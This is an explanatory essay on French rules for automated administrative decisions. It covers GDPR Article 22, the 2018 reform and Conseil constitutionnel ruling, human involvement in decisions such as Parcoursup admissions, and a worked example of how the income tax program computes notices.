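# Automated administrative decisions and the French rule on human involvement

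## What an automated administrative decision is

An automated administrative decision is a decision about a particular person that a public authority makes partly or entirely by computer. One example is the income tax notice that French households receive every year. The taxpayer declares income and family situation, a program applies the rates and thresholds in the tax rules, and the notice goes out with an amount to pay that no official has calculated. Computers are also often involved when a school-leaver is refused a place on a law degree. Applications go through Parcoursup, the national admissions platform, and a university with thousands of files for one course will commonly use a program to sort them. But an admissions committee and then the head of the university must assess the applicant's merits, and the program's ranking cannot lawfully serve as the decision.

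A machine may issue the tax notice alone but not the refusal, mostly because the law leaves more to human judgment in the refusal. Technical sophistication has little to do with it, since people wrote the rules of both programs in advance. The stakes don't explain the difference either, since a wrong tax bill can badly hurt a household.

### The terms

An individual administrative decision is an act by which a public authority settles the situation of a named person, such as a tax notice, a benefit award or the refusal of a school place. A decree that sets a benefit rate for everybody is not an individual decision.

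No French statute defines an automated administrative decision. Lanna (2026), in *France*, reports that two public bodies, the Conseil d'État (the government's legal adviser and the highest administrative court) and the Conseil national du numérique (an advisory council on digital matters), describe it as a series of computer operations, calculations and instructions on several items of data to obtain a result. This description fits an algorithm better than a decision. It would also cover what a pocket calculator does, and it omits the legally decisive question of whether anyone weighed the result before it took effect.

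*Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024) distinguishes fully automated decisions from partly automated ones. The report is by the Défenseur des droits, the independent authority that defends people in their dealings with French public services. A decision is fully automated when the computer's result alone determines its content, with no human assessment before the authority issues it. Income tax is the standard example. A decision is partly automated when the computer's result is one element among others and an official makes a real assessment, as when a département (a unit of French local government) sets the amount of a disability compensation benefit.

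If an official validates every result without checking it, the decision is still fully automated, whatever the procedure calls it. The Défenseur des droits asks for the official to take a concrete step that can change the outcome. For example, the official can do the same task as the program and choose between the two results when they differ. Classifying a decision therefore requires knowing what people do with the program's result, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

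An automated administrative decision does not require artificial intelligence. An algorithm is a finite and unambiguous series of steps that turns inputs into a result. The French government's guidance for public bodies, data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite*, counts an Excel workbook as algorithmic processing, and even a paper grid for scoring projects. The important difference between algorithms is where the steps come from. In a rule-based algorithm, people write every rule in advance. In a learning algorithm, people choose the goal, the training data and the measure of success, and the program derives rules from past data that determine which features of a file count and how much. Given enough time, an official can redo a rule-based calculation by hand and show it to the person concerned. With a learning algorithm, even the designers may be unable to follow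 the logic that led to a given result.

Discretion is the freedom that the law leaves an authority to choose between several lawful outcomes. For a given income and family situation, there is essentially one lawful amount of income tax. A university has much more discretion in admissions, where two committees could rank the same file differently and both act lawfully, because assessing merit requires judgment.

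In 2018 the French Senate's law committee tried to turn this difference into a legal test. It adopted *Amendement N° COM-60* (Joissains, 2018), which would have allowed fully automated decisions only where the program strictly applies legal rules to facts that the authority has established and legally classified by other means. Income tax easily meets this test, but university admission does not. The law that came into force sets other conditions, so the test is more useful for explaining how the two decisions differ in principle than for describing French law.

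Sensitive data are data on health, origin, opinions, religion, union membership, sexual life, genetics or biometric identity, and the law gives them special protection. French law also forbids discrimination based on sex, family situation, poverty and place of residence, but the Défenseur des droits points out that these are not sensitive data. A learning algorithm can also find a stand-in for a characteristic it was not given. For example, buying tampons is a fairly good indicator that a person is a woman. Keeping sensitive data out of a program therefore prevents some kinds of discrimination but not all.

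Profiling is any automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, for instance to analyse or predict their work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Scoring how likely a benefit claimant is to have made an error is profiling. Applying a statutory rate to the income a taxpayer has declared looks more like arithmetic than profiling.

### Three places for a person

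A person can act at more than one point in an automated decision, though people who ask for "a human in the loop" usually picture someone reading the file before the decision letter goes out.

People are first involved when they write the rules. The Agence de la biomédecine, which allocates organs for transplant in France, uses a program that scores every patient on the waiting list each time a donor heart becomes available. The legal texts require priority for patients under 18, but the agency has to define how that priority works and how it takes account of urgency. The people who settled those points decided a great deal about patients they would never meet. Monitoring and auditing a program later belong to the same kind of involvement, since they concern the whole program rather than a single file.

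A person can also decide the case by assessing the file after the computer produces a result and before the authority issues the decision. Finally, a person can hear the administrative appeal, in which someone asks the authority, rather than a court, to reconsider its decision.

The French government's impact study for the 2018 reform, the Assemblée nationale's *Etude d'impact, projet de loi relatif à la protection des données personnelles* (2017), casts doubt on whether a person placed between the algorithm and the notice achieves much. It relies instead on people who write the rules beforehand and people who correct particular decisions afterwards. An official with a thousand results to approve before the end of the week is indeed a weak safeguard, but the other two do not fully replace the review that the government was ready to give up. People who write rules consider types of case and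 can miss an unusual one, while people who hear appeals see an unusual case only if somebody brings it. Neither protects someone whose situation the rules did not foresee and who does not know enough to complain.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A tax notice has legal effects because it creates a debt. The article does not cover partly automated decisions because of the word "solely".

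The right has three exceptions. It does not apply when the decision

- is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation that controls the data;
- has the authorisation of EU law or the law of a member state, and that law also contains suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests;
- rests on the person's explicit consent.

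Public authorities mostly depend on the exception for decisions that a law authorises. For decisions based on contract or consent, the article guarantees at least that the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by a law, it requires the legislator to provide "suitable measures" but does not define them. In the Irish Data Protection Commission's public summary, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, these safeguards "may include" a right to human intervention. The GDPR's preamble and the European regulators' guidelines mention information, an explanation and a way to challenge the decision, but member states have had to work out the rest. The British bill of 2017, for example, relied on notifying people promptly and giving them three weeks to ask for the decision to be reconsidered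 or for a new one that did not rest on the algorithm alone.

Even under one of the three exceptions, a solely automated decision may use sensitive data only if the person has explicitly consented or the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, and only if suitable safeguards are in place. European legislators are considering changing the text now in force.

Lawyers have disagreed about almost every word of Article 22. De Cooman and Dejaer (2024), in *(Il)légalité de la prise de décision automatisée après SCHUFA*, begin by noting that the article is worded as a right, but most commentators read it as a ban, as do the European data protection regulators. If it only gives a right to object, an authority can automate first and wait for objections, whereas under a ban it needs one of the exceptions before it sends out the first decision. French lawyers have largely read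 it as a ban.

They also dispute what counts as the decision. In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused a loan to a person identified as OQ, relying on a score from SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA which data it had used. The company disclosed the score and a general account of its method, withheld the rest as a trade secret, and argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, in its first ruling on Article 22, held that the score was itself an automated decision where it plays a determining role in the bank's choice. Otherwise, a score that largely determined a refusal could fall outside Article 22 because the bank formally issued the refusal. The same reasoning could apply to public bodies that score files before an official opens them.

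### The French position

French law generally forbids decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based only on automated processing of personal data. Since 2018 it has exempted individual administrative decisions from that ban if the authority tells the person affected about the algorithm, keeps control of it, uses no sensitive data and allows an appeal. A human must decide the appeal, but the original decision can be fully automated.

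French law does not require a human in every automated administrative decision, though many people believe it does, probably because the law still opens with the ban and the exemption comes further down. The belief was broadly right before 2018, and it remains right for court judgments that assess a person's behaviour. When Parliament was about to introduce the exemption, a coalition of rights groups protested in OLN's *Lettre ouverte aux membres de la commission mixte paritaire* (2018), calling it a total reversal of what the law had forbidden since 1978.

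French law does not require a person to be involved in every administrative decision. University admissions committees do have to assess applicants, but this is because the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French statutes against the constitution, found that the rules on admissions require it.

### The general arguments

One reason to automate decisions is volume. An income tax system issues millions of decisions under detailed rules, and people need them on time. The impact study published by the Assemblée nationale adds that earlier automation freed officials to work on the most complicated files, and that a clear legal basis would protect decisions in which officials already had little involvement. Lower cost is another attraction, though the Défenseur des droits warns against letting staff savings drive the choice.

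Equal treatment is, to my mind, a stronger reason than cost, because the alternative to a program is not a perfectly fair official.

Officials can be biased, and two of them can treat the same file differently. A program applies the same criteria to everyone, and somebody has to write those criteria down before it can run. For example, town halls could once allocate nursery places without explaining how, while a scoring system at least leaves a record that a parent can follow. But this helps only if the authority publishes the criteria, and authorities have not always done so.

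Joissains based the case against full automation partly on such a failure. Admission post-bac, the platform that preceded Parcoursup, ranked applicants for university courses by unpublished criteria that had a shaky legal basis and were not set out in any regulation. The administration had in effect made rules while avoiding the procedure for making them, and could then blame the machine. Joissains also feared that a program could not take account of circumstances its designers had not thought of, however much they deserved attention. With learning algorithms, an authority could even refuse people on criteria that nobody knew, including the authority itself.

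Rigidity and opacity matter more in a public service than in a shop, because the user usually cannot go elsewhere. They also make errors harder to correct. A mistake in a rule affects every file the rule covers, while a clerk's mistake affects only one. The remedy is to appeal, which helps only people who suspect that something went wrong. The Défenseur des droits receives few complaints about algorithms, and explains that people contest the result they got and cannot see the process behind it. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that the programs make few mistakes.

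## The 2018 law that let French authorities decide by algorithm

The ban that Parliament loosened in 2018 dated from the law on computing, files and freedoms of 6 January 1978, which also created the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The impact study published by the Assemblée nationale traces the ban to the Tricot report of 1975. The commission that wrote the report urged administrations to treat a computer's analysis as one working tool among others and never to rely on its conclusions alone. When the bill reached the Senate, the law committee feared that this "mode of judgment" would replace the traditional ones and make judgments automatic where nuance, "not to say delicacy", was often needed. The Défenseur des droits quotes the committee's passage.

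The Tricot commission distrusted any conclusion that came from a computer alone, while the senators were concerned with the judging of people. The sentence Parliament enacted is closer to the senators' concern.

### What the earlier texts banned

Article 2 of the 1978 law forbade any administrative or private decision "involving an assessment of human behaviour" if its only basis was automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. The law was stricter for court judgments, which could not rely on such a profile even in part.

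In 2004 Parliament rewrote the ban and moved it to Article 10. The consolidated *Loi n° 78-17 du 6 janvier 1978* (1978) contains the wording that applied until 2018. The new version dropped the condition about human behaviour, so the ban covered any decision with legal effects on a person. But it applied only if the decision was based solely on processing intended to define the person's profile or to assess aspects of their personality. It did not cover decisions made for a contract after the person had had a chance to comment, or decisions that granted what the person had asked for.

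The 2018 wording dropped the reference to a profile as a condition and kept it only as an example.

| Year and article | Decisions under the ban (court judgments apart) | Processing that could not be the sole basis | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978, Article 2 | Administrative or private decisions that assess human behaviour | Processing that defines a profile or personality | None |
| 2004, Article 10 | Decisions with legal effects | Processing intended to define a profile or assess personality | Some contract decisions; decisions granting a request |
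| 2018, Article 10 (Article 47 since 2019) | Decisions with legal effects or a significant effect on the person | Any automated processing of personal data, including profiling | Contract or consent; individual administrative decisions, under conditions |

Calculating income tax does not involve profiling, so the ban, as worded in 1978 and 2004, arguably never covered tax notices. The Défenseur des droits nevertheless writes that French law had prohibited fully automated individual decisions throughout the administration since 1978.

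*Rapport sur le projet de loi relatif à la protection des données* (Joissains, 2018), written for the Senate's law committee, explains how the gap between the text and this description arose. The preparatory work for the 2004 wording shows that Parliament meant to regulate profiling. But the words about profile and personality were hard to define, and the CNIL, and sometimes the courts, disregarded them. Joissains cites a 2010 Conseil d'État judgment and the formal notice about Admission post-bac that the CNIL sent the education ministry in August 2017.

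The CNIL wavered between the two readings in its opinion on the 2018 bill. It observed that Article 10 covered only processing meant to assess a person, but a few paragraphs later it described a "general and major principle" of systematic human intervention in decisions with legal effects. That description is too broad if Article 10 is as limited as the CNIL first said.

The Conseil constitutionnel had addressed the question briefly in March 2003, in a ruling on files that authorities could consult before taking administrative decisions. It quoted the sentence from the 1978 law in full, including the words about profile and personality, and concluded that the data in the files would only be one element of the decision. The ruling shows that the rule mattered for decisions based on files about people, but it doesn't settle whether the rule applied to a plain calculation.

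The Défenseur des droits therefore gave a fair description of how the regulator applied the law, but a doubtful one of what Parliament had written. Under the wide reading, a tax notice that no official had assessed was unlawful. Yet the government listed tax calculation in its 2017 impact study among the uses of algorithms that caused no controversy.

Parliament had wanted the 2004 text to regulate the automated scoring of job applicants, borrowers and insurance customers, but Joissains points out that refusing to sign a contract with someone is not a decision with legal effects on them. The article may therefore not have covered the scoring it was written for, while the regulator applied it to decisions that its wording did not clearly cover.

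### The government's case

The CNIL and Joissains both read Article 22 of the GDPR, which was to apply from 25 May 2018, as covering automated processing in general, with profiling as one case. On that reading, an automated tax notice would need an exemption in national law from that date, whatever the wording of the 1978 law had meant. The government chose to exempt individual administrative decisions as a class, though it could have written a narrower exemption for tax and similar calculations.

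In the impact study, the government compared this choice with leaving Article 10 unchanged. It, too, adopted the wide reading, under which the article required a human step between the algorithm's result and the issuing of any decision. It called this an absolute ban and rejected keeping it, arguing that a human step did not always seem necessary to protect people's rights, such as when calculating income tax. The government also argued that the ban would hold back an administration that was turning to algorithms, especially for mass decisions that regulations govern closely and that people need quickly.

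In return, the government offered the safeguards that are now the conditions of the exemption. It excluded sensitive data altogether, which went further than the GDPR required. The government wrote that the main issue was to prohibit "black box" algorithms, whose workings nobody can follow. It wanted algorithms to be explainable, meaning made up of separate and intelligible rules, and maintained that public bodies could not use trade secrecy to keep them hidden.

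The impact study's example of income tax is a good argument for automating tax notices. It is a weaker argument for the exemption the government proposed, because the bill did not limit that exemption to closely regulated mass decisions. An authority could also use it where the law leaves a wide choice, and could base the decision on a profile of the person. The old texts had banned profile-based decisions most clearly. The income tax example therefore supported the part of the reform that changed the law least, and the study offers much less support for the larger changes.

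The Conseil d'Etat remarked that the bill's impact study, though long, shed little light on the government's strategic choices. The CNIL regretted that there had been no thorough assessment before the change to Article 10.

The CNIL also objected to the substance of the change, which it called considerable in scope. It argued that the right of appeal, which already existed for every administrative decision, could not by itself count as the "suitable measures" the GDPR requires, and that existing transparency duties were not enough either. It suggested that the legislature might provide for human checks to guarantee control of the algorithm or, in some cases, give people time to comment before the authority issued its decision.

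The first suggestion has a counterpart in the law. As the Conseil d'État wished, the government added a duty for the authority to keep control of the processing and how it evolves. The second suggestion is not a condition of the exemption, so the exemption gives the person affected no general right to be heard before the computer's result takes effect.

The Assemblée nationale accepted the exemption and tightened the text around it. The rapporteur, Paula Forteza, gave the article its present structure, a ban followed by a list of exceptions. In *Amendement n° CL235*, Forteza (2018) presented this as almost a drafting change, meant to make the principle clearer.

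A second change was more substantive. The bill required the authority to control its algorithm but did not define control. *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018) required enough control for the authority to be able to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it had applied the processing to them. The stated purpose was to stop authorities from deciding automatically with algorithms they no longer controlled and could not explain, such as deep learning, in which a program adjusts a very large number of internal values by training on data.

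### The Senate's counter-proposals

Joissains accepted that an official need not check the calculation when a spreadsheet has worked out someone's tax. She disagreed with the government over whether the law should treat assessing a tax, admitting a student and expelling a foreigner alike. The government's exemption made no distinction of principle between them, because all three are individual administrative decisions.

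Her answer relied on an old idea in French administrative law, *compétence liée* or bound competence. An authority has bound competence when the law dictates the outcome once the facts and their legal classification are settled. For example, if the rules of a competitive examination limit each candidate to three attempts, the authority must reject an application for a fourth, and a computer can do that as well as an official. French courts have also found bound competence where a civil servant reaches the age limit for retirement, and where a criminal court has barred an employee from all public posts.

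The committee's test therefore allowed full automation only for the strict application of legal rules to facts already classified by other means. The last condition matters most. Suppose a benefit is higher for people who live alone. Under the test, a program could multiply an amount by a rate, but it could not decide whether two people who share a flat "live together" under the rules, for instance by inferring it from their shared address, because that is a legal classification.

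A drawback of the test is that authorities would have had to identify, for every automated procedure, where the program classified a situation as well as calculating. In many procedures the answer would have been awkward, because officials often adopt the classification the claimant chose by ticking a box. But the test would at least have made authorities examine their procedures.

Joissains saw drawbacks as well as benefits in discretion. Her report cites Roger-François Gauthier, a specialist in education policy, who credited Admission post-bac with ending a "mafia-like" system in which favours played a part.

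The committee's proposal was also less strict than it looks from the test alone. Joissains separately exempted acts that the administration takes in using its powers of inspection and investigation, so a program that picked out households for a check would have escaped the ban without meeting the test. The exception was large, since selecting files for inspection is one of the main uses of profiling in public administration.

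The two houses did not reach agreement, so the deputies adopted the final text, the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi relatif à la protection des données personnelles* (2018), on 14 May under the constitutional procedure that gives them the last word. It dropped the Senate's test but kept other parts of the Senate's amendment. The ban covers all automated processing and any decision that significantly affects a person, much as Joissains had proposed. An authority may not decide an administrative appeal by automated processing alone. The penalty she wanted for failing to mention the algorithm, nullity of the decision, has applied to fully automated decisions since July 2020.

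In the same law, Parliament extended the ban to every kind of automated processing but exempted most of the administration's decisions from it.

### Decision 2018-765 DC

On 16 May, before the law came into force, a group of senators referred it to the Conseil constitutionnel, which ruled on 12 June. Paragraphs 65 to 72 of its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) deal with algorithms.

The senators' main complaint about the new exemption was that an authority that decides solely by algorithm gives up its power to assess individual situations. They argued that this breached both the guarantee of rights in Article 16 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which has constitutional force in France, and Article 21 of the Constitution, which gives the Prime Minister the power to make regulations.

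The senators also argued that some learning algorithms can revise the rules they apply, so an administration using one would not know the rules behind its own decision. They said it would in effect have handed its rule-making power to the program, and that it could not publish the rules, as the law requires for regulations, because they could not be fixed in advance. As a last resort, the senators argued that the provisions had no legal content or were too complex to understand.

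In paragraph 69, the Conseil constitutionnel noted that the law allows an authority to assess a person's situation by algorithm alone, using "rules and criteria defined in advance" by the body responsible for the processing. The law does not let the authority take decisions without a legal basis or apply any rules other than those in force. The judges concluded that the law had not transferred the rule-making power, since people still make the rules that the program applies.

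Paragraph 70 contains the three conditions that the judges drew from the law:

1. **Disclosure.** The decision must state explicitly that it rests on an algorithm, and the authority must give the person the main characteristics of its operation on request.
2. **Appeal.** The person must be able to make an administrative appeal, and the authority must then decide without relying exclusively on the algorithm. If the case goes to court, the judge can require the authority to hand over the algorithm's characteristics.
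3. **No sensitive data.** An authority cannot rely on an algorithm alone if the processing uses any of the sensitive data that the law lists.

The Conseil constitutionnel derived a further limit from the first condition, on disclosure. French law on access to documents protects certain secrets and public interests, including national defence, public security and the detection of offences. If an authority cannot disclose how an algorithm works without harming one of them, it may not base an individual decision solely on that algorithm. Without this limit, an authority could have formally met the disclosure condition and then refused every request. An authority that keeps its method secret so that fraudsters cannot get round it must therefore involve an official in the decision.

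The third condition also prevents an authority from fully automating a benefit decision that depends on the claimant's illness, because the program would have to use health data. The Défenseur des droits notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union has recently interpreted sensitive data broadly, to include data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, and asks whether information that reveals a disability should count as health data. If courts settle on this broad view, French authorities will be allowed to fully automate fewer decisions, even if Article 47 does not change.

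In paragraph 71, the Conseil constitutionnel held that the authority must control the processing and its changes well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. The Conseil concluded that an authority therefore may not rely solely on learning algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's "control and validation". In paragraph 72, it rejected the senators' complaints and upheld the provision.

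The ruling is narrower than a ban on artificial intelligence in administrative decisions, though people often describe it as one. An authority could train a program on past files, obtain a short list of thresholds, freeze them, and have officials read and approve them. This program would probably be allowed, because it does not revise its rules while deciding cases and officials have validated them. A program that adjusted its thresholds every night based on that day's files would not be allowed unless the authority approved each new version.

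The wording on self-revision does not cover a frozen deep-learning system, which no longer rewrites its own rules. The duty to explain probably does, which was Forteza's stated aim in adding it. An official can validate a system by testing its results without understanding how it reached them, but giving an explanation that the person can follow requires some understanding of the reasons. The ruling does not define validation, so the limits on opaque systems depend mainly on the duty to explain.

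### The present conditions, and the senators' objection

The article kept this content when it became Article 47 in 2019. A public authority may take an individual administrative decision by automated processing alone if:

- the decision carries an explicit notice that an algorithm produced it, and the authority explains the algorithm's rules and main characteristics on request;
- the processing uses no sensitive data;
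- the person can make an administrative appeal, which the authority may not decide by automated processing alone;
- the authority keeps control of the processing and its changes, so that it can explain in detail how it applied to the person.

The 2018 ruling adds limits on secret and self-revising algorithms to these conditions. The law requires authorities to inform and explain, but that does not establish how well they do so in practice.

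None of the conditions concerns discretion, the subject of the senators' main complaint. The Conseil constitutionnel answered one half of that complaint much better than the other. The senators feared that the power to make rules would pass to machines, and the Conseil's answer to this is solid, at least for rule-based algorithms, because people write the rules beforehand and remain answerable for them. The reference to the law in force also helps applicants. If a program ranks people by criteria that appear in no legal text, as Admission post-bac did for some university courses, applicants can argue that the authority has applied rules other than the law.

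In the other half of their complaint, the senators argued that an authority gives up its discretion to judge each case when it lets a program decide. The judges replied that the program follows criteria fixed in advance. That reply comes close to assuming what the senators disputed, because fixing every criterion in advance is a way of giving up discretion.

Automating a tax notice does no harm in this respect, because officials have no discretion over it. But a town does have discretion over a hardship grant that it "may" award to households in difficulty. Suppose the town programs an income ceiling and a minimum number of children, and a family just above the ceiling has lost its furniture in a fire. An official reading the file could make an exception, but the program has no field for the fire and would reject the application.

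One defence of the ruling is that the Conseil constitutionnel could decide only whether the law was constitutional, not whether it was wise. Parliament could replace the hardship grant with a fixed scale, and it is hard to see which constitutional rule would stop it. On this view, nobody has a constitutional right to an official's discretion. An appeal would also let a person take the fire into account, provided that the family knows it can appeal and does so.

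However, Parliament did not replace the grant with a fixed scale. The law still uses the word "may", and the town has turned that choice into a formula. French administrative courts have long let an authority set guidelines for using its discretion, provided it examines each situation and remains free to depart from them (the leading case is *Crédit foncier de France*, from 1970). A program that decides alone cannot depart from its guidelines. Because the Conseil constitutionnel insisted that the 2018 law lets authorities apply only the law in force, one can reasonably argue that this older requirement still stands. A town that automated its hardship grant could then satisfy every condition in Article 47 and still lose in court, because nobody had examined the family's situation before refusing.

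## Income tax: a decision computed from fixed rules

Income tax, the government's main example in 2017, does not raise the same problem as the hardship grant because the tax code leaves officials no choice about the amount. An official who felt sorry for a family after a fire could not lawfully apply a lower rate to its income. In France, computers now do most of the work of establishing the facts and calculating the tax.

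### From the payslip to the notice

Employers, pension funds and banks report to the tax authority, the Direction générale des finances publiques (DGFiP), what they paid each person during the year. The DGFiP enters these amounts on the return before the taxpayer opens it. The taxpayer checks them, corrects any mistakes and adds anything no third party has reported, such as maintenance paid to a former spouse. According to Service Public's *Income tax* (2026), a government information page, taxpayers must keep their supporting documents for three years in case the administration asks for them.

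Some households qualify for an "automatic declaration" and do not have to file a return. They qualify if the DGFiP taxed them the year before only on income it had filled in itself, and if they reported no change in their situation apart from a new child. In the spring they receive the figures that the DGFiP holds. If the figures are right, they do nothing, and their silence counts as a return. An income figure can then pass from an employer's payroll software to a tax notice without any official or taxpayer doing anything.

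Filing a return matters even for people who owe no tax. At the start of the 2026 season, the DGFiP (2026) warned that households that missed the filing period would not receive a notice of non-taxation in September, which would cut them off from some social benefits, including housing aid. Other authorities therefore rely on the tax calculation, and a mistake in it can cause errors in their decisions.

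The DGFiP scheduled the 2026 notices to appear in taxpayers' online accounts in the last week of July and to arrive on paper between 23 July and 28 August. Employers and pension funds have withheld income tax every month since 2019, so for most people the notice only settles any difference, with a refund or a balance to pay.

### The calculation

Parliament sets the income tax scale every year. No budget was in place on 1 January 2026, so the government collected taxes on the old scale under a special law of 26 December 2025. The budget law promulgated on 19 February 2026 then raised the brackets by 0.9% to follow inflation, according to Service Public. The new scale applies to income earned in 2025.

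| Taxable income per family share | Rate on that slice |
|---|---|
| Up to €11,600 | 0% |
| €11,601 to €29,579 | 11% |
| €29,580 to €84,577 | 30% |
| €84,578 to €181,917 | 41% |
| Above €181,917 | 45% |

Each rate applies only to the income inside its bracket, so a person who earns €29,580 pays 30% on the last euro and the lower rates on the rest.

Family shares adjust the tax to the size of the household. A single person has one share and a married couple has two. The first two children add half a share each, and every further child adds a whole one. The program divides the household's taxable income by the number of shares, applies the scale to the result, and multiplies the tax by the number of shares. Because the rates rise with income, dividing the income first keeps more of it in the lower brackets.

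Small tax bills also get a discount, the *décote*. According to *Calcul de l'impôt*, a chapter of the official tax brochure on impots.gouv.fr, a couple whose tax is less than €3,277 gets a discount of €1,483 minus 45.25% of that tax. A single person whose tax is less than €1,982 gets €897 minus 45.25% of that tax.

| Step | Single person, €30,000 | Couple with two children, €60,000 |
|---|---|---|
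| Family shares | 1 | 3 |
| Income per share | €30,000 | €20,000 |
| Tax on the 11% slice | €17,979 × 11% = €1,977.69 | €8,400 × 11% = €924.00 |
| Tax on the 30% slice | €421 × 30% = €126.30 | None |
| Tax per share | €2,103.99 | €924.00 |
| Tax for all shares | €2,103.99 | €2,772.00 |
| Discount | None | €1,483 − €1,254.33 = €228.67 |
| Tax due, to the nearest euro | €2,104 | €2,543 |

The same couple without children would owe €4,208, so having two children reduces their tax by €1,665. The discount also raises the effective tax rate on extra income. If the couple with children earned another €100, their tax before the discount would rise by €11 and the discount would shrink by about €5, so they would pay nearly 16% on that €100 despite being in the 11% bracket.

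A cap limits the tax reduction that high-income households receive for children to €1,807 per extra half-share. By the method in the table, a couple with two children and an income of €100,000 would owe €9,312, compared with €16,208 without the children. The difference of €6,896 exceeds their cap of €3,614, so they owe €16,208 minus €3,614, or €12,594. The program must calculate the tax both with and without the children to determine whether the cap applies.

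The DGFiP does not collect a tax bill of less than €61. A single person with a taxable income of €17,500, for example, has a calculated tax of €46 and so pays nothing.

### Why no official needs to look

The DGFiP has used an algorithm for this calculation for decades, as the Défenseur des droits notes. It caused little controversy because there is only one correct amount for the couple's tax, and a taxpayer can work it out by hand from the brochure. Taxpayers can also check most of the inputs against their payslips and bank statements.

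Hurlin (2026), in *Impôts 2026, le Vaucluse à l'heure de la déclaration*, reports 41.5 million tax households in France, of which 19.6 million pay income tax. The official count for 2022 income was 40.7 million, of which 18.2 million paid (DGFiP, *L'impôt sur les revenus perçus en 2022*, 2024).

If officials spent five minutes on each of the 41.5 million files, the work would take about 3.5 million hours, or the yearly working time of some 2,150 people, which a large administration could perhaps provide. But the work would have to fit into the roughly seven weeks between the last returns and the first notices, so the DGFiP would need around 14,000 officials at once.

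They would find very little, because they would be looking at the same figures as the program and could lawfully do nothing except recalculate. The taxpayer is the person most likely to know that a figure is wrong, so it makes sense to focus on letting taxpayers correct their returns, both before the deadline and after the notice arrives. The Connexion's *Completing the declaration and signing/corrections* describes an online correction service that usually runs from August to December and leads to a new notice.

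Income tax does involve some judgment, because the tax code contains concepts that need interpreting, and the taxpayer interprets them by ticking a box. A single parent, for example, gets an extra half-share for living alone with a child. On €30,000 of taxable income with one child, the parent owes €189 with that box ticked and €1,116 without it, a difference of €927 a year. Whether someone lives alone may be obvious, or it may be unclear because a partner stays four nights a week and keeps a flat elsewhere. The program cannot tell these cases apart, so it uses the classification on the return.

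This arrangement only just satisfies the Senate committee's 2018 test, because the taxpayer does the classifying rather than the program. Officials review the classification only if they later audit the return, and programs help choose which returns to audit. A parent who overlooks the box loses the €927, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the mistake.

### The source code

An outsider needs the program's source code to check that the program follows the published rules, but for years the DGFiP did not release it. After a researcher requested the code, the Commission d'accès aux documents administratifs (CADA), which gives opinions on requests for public documents, found in January 2015 that it was an administrative document that the public could obtain. The administrative court in Paris agreed in March 2016, and the DGFiP published the code the following month at an event for programmers.

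The published code could not be run on its own. The programmers had written it in M, a language that the DGFiP designed for its own use around 1990. In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021), Denis Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Jonathan Protzenko explain that the published files left out important pieces, including the compiler, which turns M into instructions a machine can execute, and a hand-written layer that runs the central calculation several times for the same household, as some tax rules require.

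The three researchers reverse-engineered M's behavior, wrote a new compiler called Mlang, and validated it against the DGFiP's private test cases. They reported that the official system was getting harder to maintain, because programmers had built workarounds for recent changes in tax law and the people who understood the old code were leaving. By then the DGFiP was moving its own production system to Mlang, although it had resisted the document request that led to this work.

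The validation has a limit, though. Mlang reproduces what the official program does, including any errors DGFiP programmers made in interpreting the tax code.

Translating a statute into code always involves some interpretation, even where the law looks purely arithmetical. For example, the brochure requires both taxable income and tax to be rounded to the nearest euro. A single person with a taxable income of €20,704 has a tax of €1,001.44 before the discount. This person owes €558 if the program rounds only at the end, but €557 if it rounds the tax to €1,001 before working out the discount. A programmer has to choose one method, and similar choices about deductions or family situations can change the bill by much more.

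*Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (2021), by Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Protzenko, presents a language designed to make such choices visible. In Catala, the programmer copies the text of the law into the file and writes the code for each passage directly beneath it, so that a lawyer can read the two together. Statutes typically state a general rule and put the exceptions elsewhere, sometimes in another chapter. Catala lets the programmer write them the same way, as a general case and separate exceptions that override it, while most languages require the programmer to combine them in one chain of conditions.

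The researchers tried it on an American income tax provision and on French family benefits, and found a bug in the official implementation of the benefits. One bug in one benefit is little evidence of how many bugs the tax program has. But it shows that a rule-based system can misapply the law without anyone noticing, even where the rules are public and many families receive the result.

### The people who remain

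The first people involved in an income tax bill are the DGFiP's programmers, who write the program that computes it, and the tax lawyers who instruct them. They affect the bills more than anyone who later deals with a single file. In 2026 they had the final scale on 19 February, and filing opened in April.

Under article 1658 of the tax code, which French Business Law reproduces in French and English, the State collects direct taxes mainly through "rolls", and an order of the DGFiP's director general or of the prefect makes them enforceable. A roll is a list of taxpayers that gives each one's name, type of tax, taxable amount, rate and sum to pay, according to the DGFiP's *Mise en recouvrement et paiement des impôts des particuliers* (2019). The notice that the household receives is an extract from the roll.

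There is a signature behind every income tax notice. It turns a list of numbers into debts that the State can recover by force, and it fixes the date from which the periods for payment and for claims run. The prefect could already delegate the power to sign to senior tax officials. In the 2021 budget, the government used the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° II-3210* to let the director general delegate his signature too, to officials of the top civil service grade.

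The decision on each household comes from the program alone, even though an official approves the roll. The roll covers a whole class of taxpayers, and the official does not assess each household on it, so the approval is a weak argument that the notice is not fully automated. The signature matters for accountability, since it attaches the tax to an office that must answer for it. The model notice that data.gouv.fr offers to public bodies uses calculating the tax due as its example of an algorithm's purpose.

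The third group handles claims. A taxpayer who thinks the amount is wrong can file a claim until 31 December of the second year after the DGFiP issues the roll, so until the end of 2028 for a notice from July 2026. Article 47 requires a person to take part in the answer. If the taxpayer instead changes a figure through the online correction service and the program runs again, the result is a second automated decision rather than an appeal.

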